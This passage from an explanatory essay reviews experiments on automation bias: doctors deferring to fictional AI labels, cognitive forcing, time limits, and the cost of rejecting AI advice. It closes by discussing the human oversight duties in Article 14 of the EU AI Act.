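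A second experiment, with 118 other doctors, used a drug that did nothing. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (0 to 100) | 68 | 47 | 0 for both |

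When the drug was effective, following the labels made them look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them got the drug. The typical doctor also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. The same problem arises in Wason's number puzzle. A doctor could avoid it only by withholding a promising drug from more patients, which would be hard to justify in a real clinic.

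This can't explain the gap in ratings for the useless drug, because both groups recovered equally often whatever the doctors did. In that case, the doctors seem to have trusted the label over what they had seen.

Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this may have been reasonable deference. The doctors knew nothing about the invented disease and probably assumed that somebody had validated the AI. This is a good defence of their first few treatment decisions, but a weaker defence of the ratings they gave after 60 patients. Neither experiment tested a warning. Because the AI's labels were never informative, the results also don't show how often doctors reject good advice.

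### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgment at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. Examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs in hospitals. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach on AI advice with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and was wrong a quarter of the time.

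In one forcing design, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion. The two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
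|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it | | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, the figures imply that participants rejected about 28% of its correct suggestions with the ordinary designs and 33% with forcing. In the formula above, *x* is 19 points, *y* is about 5 and *r* is 0.75, which gives a net gain of about one point. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, forcing would have lowered their accuracy by two or three points.

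Buçinca and colleagues also report lower user satisfaction with the forcing designs. On five-point scales, participants rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though both of these differences could be due to chance. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. That may not be a drawback of forcing, because people who catch an AI's errors have good reason to trust it less.

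Satisfaction fell most clearly among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking. Their trust dropped from 3.89 to 3.56, while the other participants' trust didn't change. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking and so widens the gap between them and everyone else. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of people choosing the right ingredient rose by 21 percentage points in that group and 17 in the other. The benefit was clearly unequal only for the complete answer, which also required choosing the best replacement.

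The three forcing designs did not differ detectably. Fogliato and colleagues later tested the answer-first version with veterinary radiologists and found a similar trade-off between resisting bad advice and using good advice.

### Ten seconds or twenty-five

The 30-second delay came before the AI's suggestion appeared. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead varied how long people had after it appeared. They told 47 online participants that an AI was 85% accurate and asked them to predict, with its help, whether students would pass a class. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to see who would notice.

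Participants accepted 52% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25 seconds. In the other 28 cases, they rejected about 10% of the AI's predictions under either time limit. Those cases included a few of the AI's genuine mistakes, so the 10% may include some wrong advice, but there is no sign that extra time made people reject more correct advice.

This trade-off is better than the one cognitive forcing achieved, but the evidence is thin. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the estimated effect of time was barely distinguishable from zero. Still, the result is consistent with how the pathologists relied more on the AI when a countdown rushed them.

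Few courts or hospitals can give every case more time, so Rastogi and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 479 people, on how to divide a fixed amount of time among cases. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another had the same limits and also saw whether confidence was low or high. Two comparison groups had the same average time, one with a constant limit and the other with a limit that varied at random.

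Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all four groups with AI, and 61.9% among people who worked without it. People who saw the confidence label accepted 56% of the AI's low-confidence mistakes, compared with 62% to 64% in the other three groups with AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the time.

Changing the time limits without explaining them may have backfired. Participants in this condition rejected 16% of the AI's high-confidence predictions, most of which were right, compared with about 12% in the two comparison groups. The researchers suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because they had the most time to examine it when its predictions were weakest.

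### When rejecting the advice takes more work

All the measures so far aim to make people less ready to accept advice. Software often does the opposite by making advice more work to reject than to accept. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work in an experiment with 2,784 people.

Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table from a report and the AI's figure, and judged whether the figure was correct. Half of the participants, chosen at random, only had to answer "incorrect" to reject a figure. The other half also had to type in the correct figure.

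People who had to supply a correction accepted more of the wrong figures and rejected fewer of the right ones. They were slightly more accurate (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. The paper's abstract mentions only that they accepted more wrong figures, which makes the requirement look purely harmful.

Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in corrections to people avoiding work. That is probably part of the reason, but typing in the correct figure also involves checking it. Someone who suspects an error, looks up the true value and finds that it matches the AI's will withdraw the objection. Having to give a reason for overriding, as the doctors in Tennessee did, adds effort but doesn't necessarily prompt this kind of check.

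The balance also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers scored seven tables per person, and the AI's figure was wrong in four. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would raise overall accuracy by more, because there would be more correct figures to protect. A manager who looked only at accuracy would approve of the extra work, even though more of the AI's rare errors got through, and in a cancer clinic those could be the errors that matter most.

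To avoid this, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's output and another correct whatever the first group flags. Rejecting a figure would then mean no extra work for the first group, though they would presumably go back to rejecting more figures that were right.

The experiment also tested whether early errors make people more careful. Half of the participants saw three wrong figures at the start and half saw three right ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the rest. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help either. Participants who had said a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but scepticism is bound to improve accuracy when most of the suggestions are wrong.

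Some errors were too hard for the participants to catch. They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count. A warning or more time will do little to help someone who doesn't know those rules.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit the harm from high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits and override its output.

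These oversight duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a regulation adopted this year postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, policing and the courts. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The postponement did not change the duties themselves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

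If Article 14 is meant to stop an AI's errors from becoming people's decisions, it is not enough for people to know that the AI makes errors. Most participants in the third Deusto experiment knew that it did, with or without the warning, and still followed about a third of its wrong advice. Doctors in the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT were also still susceptible to wrong advice after training.

But Article 14 calls for people to be aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. The Deusto warnings said that AI can be wrong, but not that people often follow it when they would have done better alone. Kupfer and colleagues' reminder of responsibility came closer because it was about the person instead of the machine, but it didn't increase checking. None of these experiments tested a direct warning about automation bias, which might work better or might make people reject more correct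 advice.

The duty to help overseers understand a system's limits looks more promising if developers have to say which kinds of case the system gets wrong. Users could then save the extra time and suspicion for those cases and accept the rest of the advice as before. But Vicente and Matute note that current law doesn't define adequate oversight, so a developer might try to meet the awareness requirement with a one-sentence warning on the screen. The warning they tested reduced the rate at which participants followed wrong advice by 13 percentage points in one experiment and by three in the next. A hospital could test such a warning on its own staff by having them work through old cases with known diagnoses, some with the warning and some without, and counting both the wrong advice they accept and the right advice they reject.
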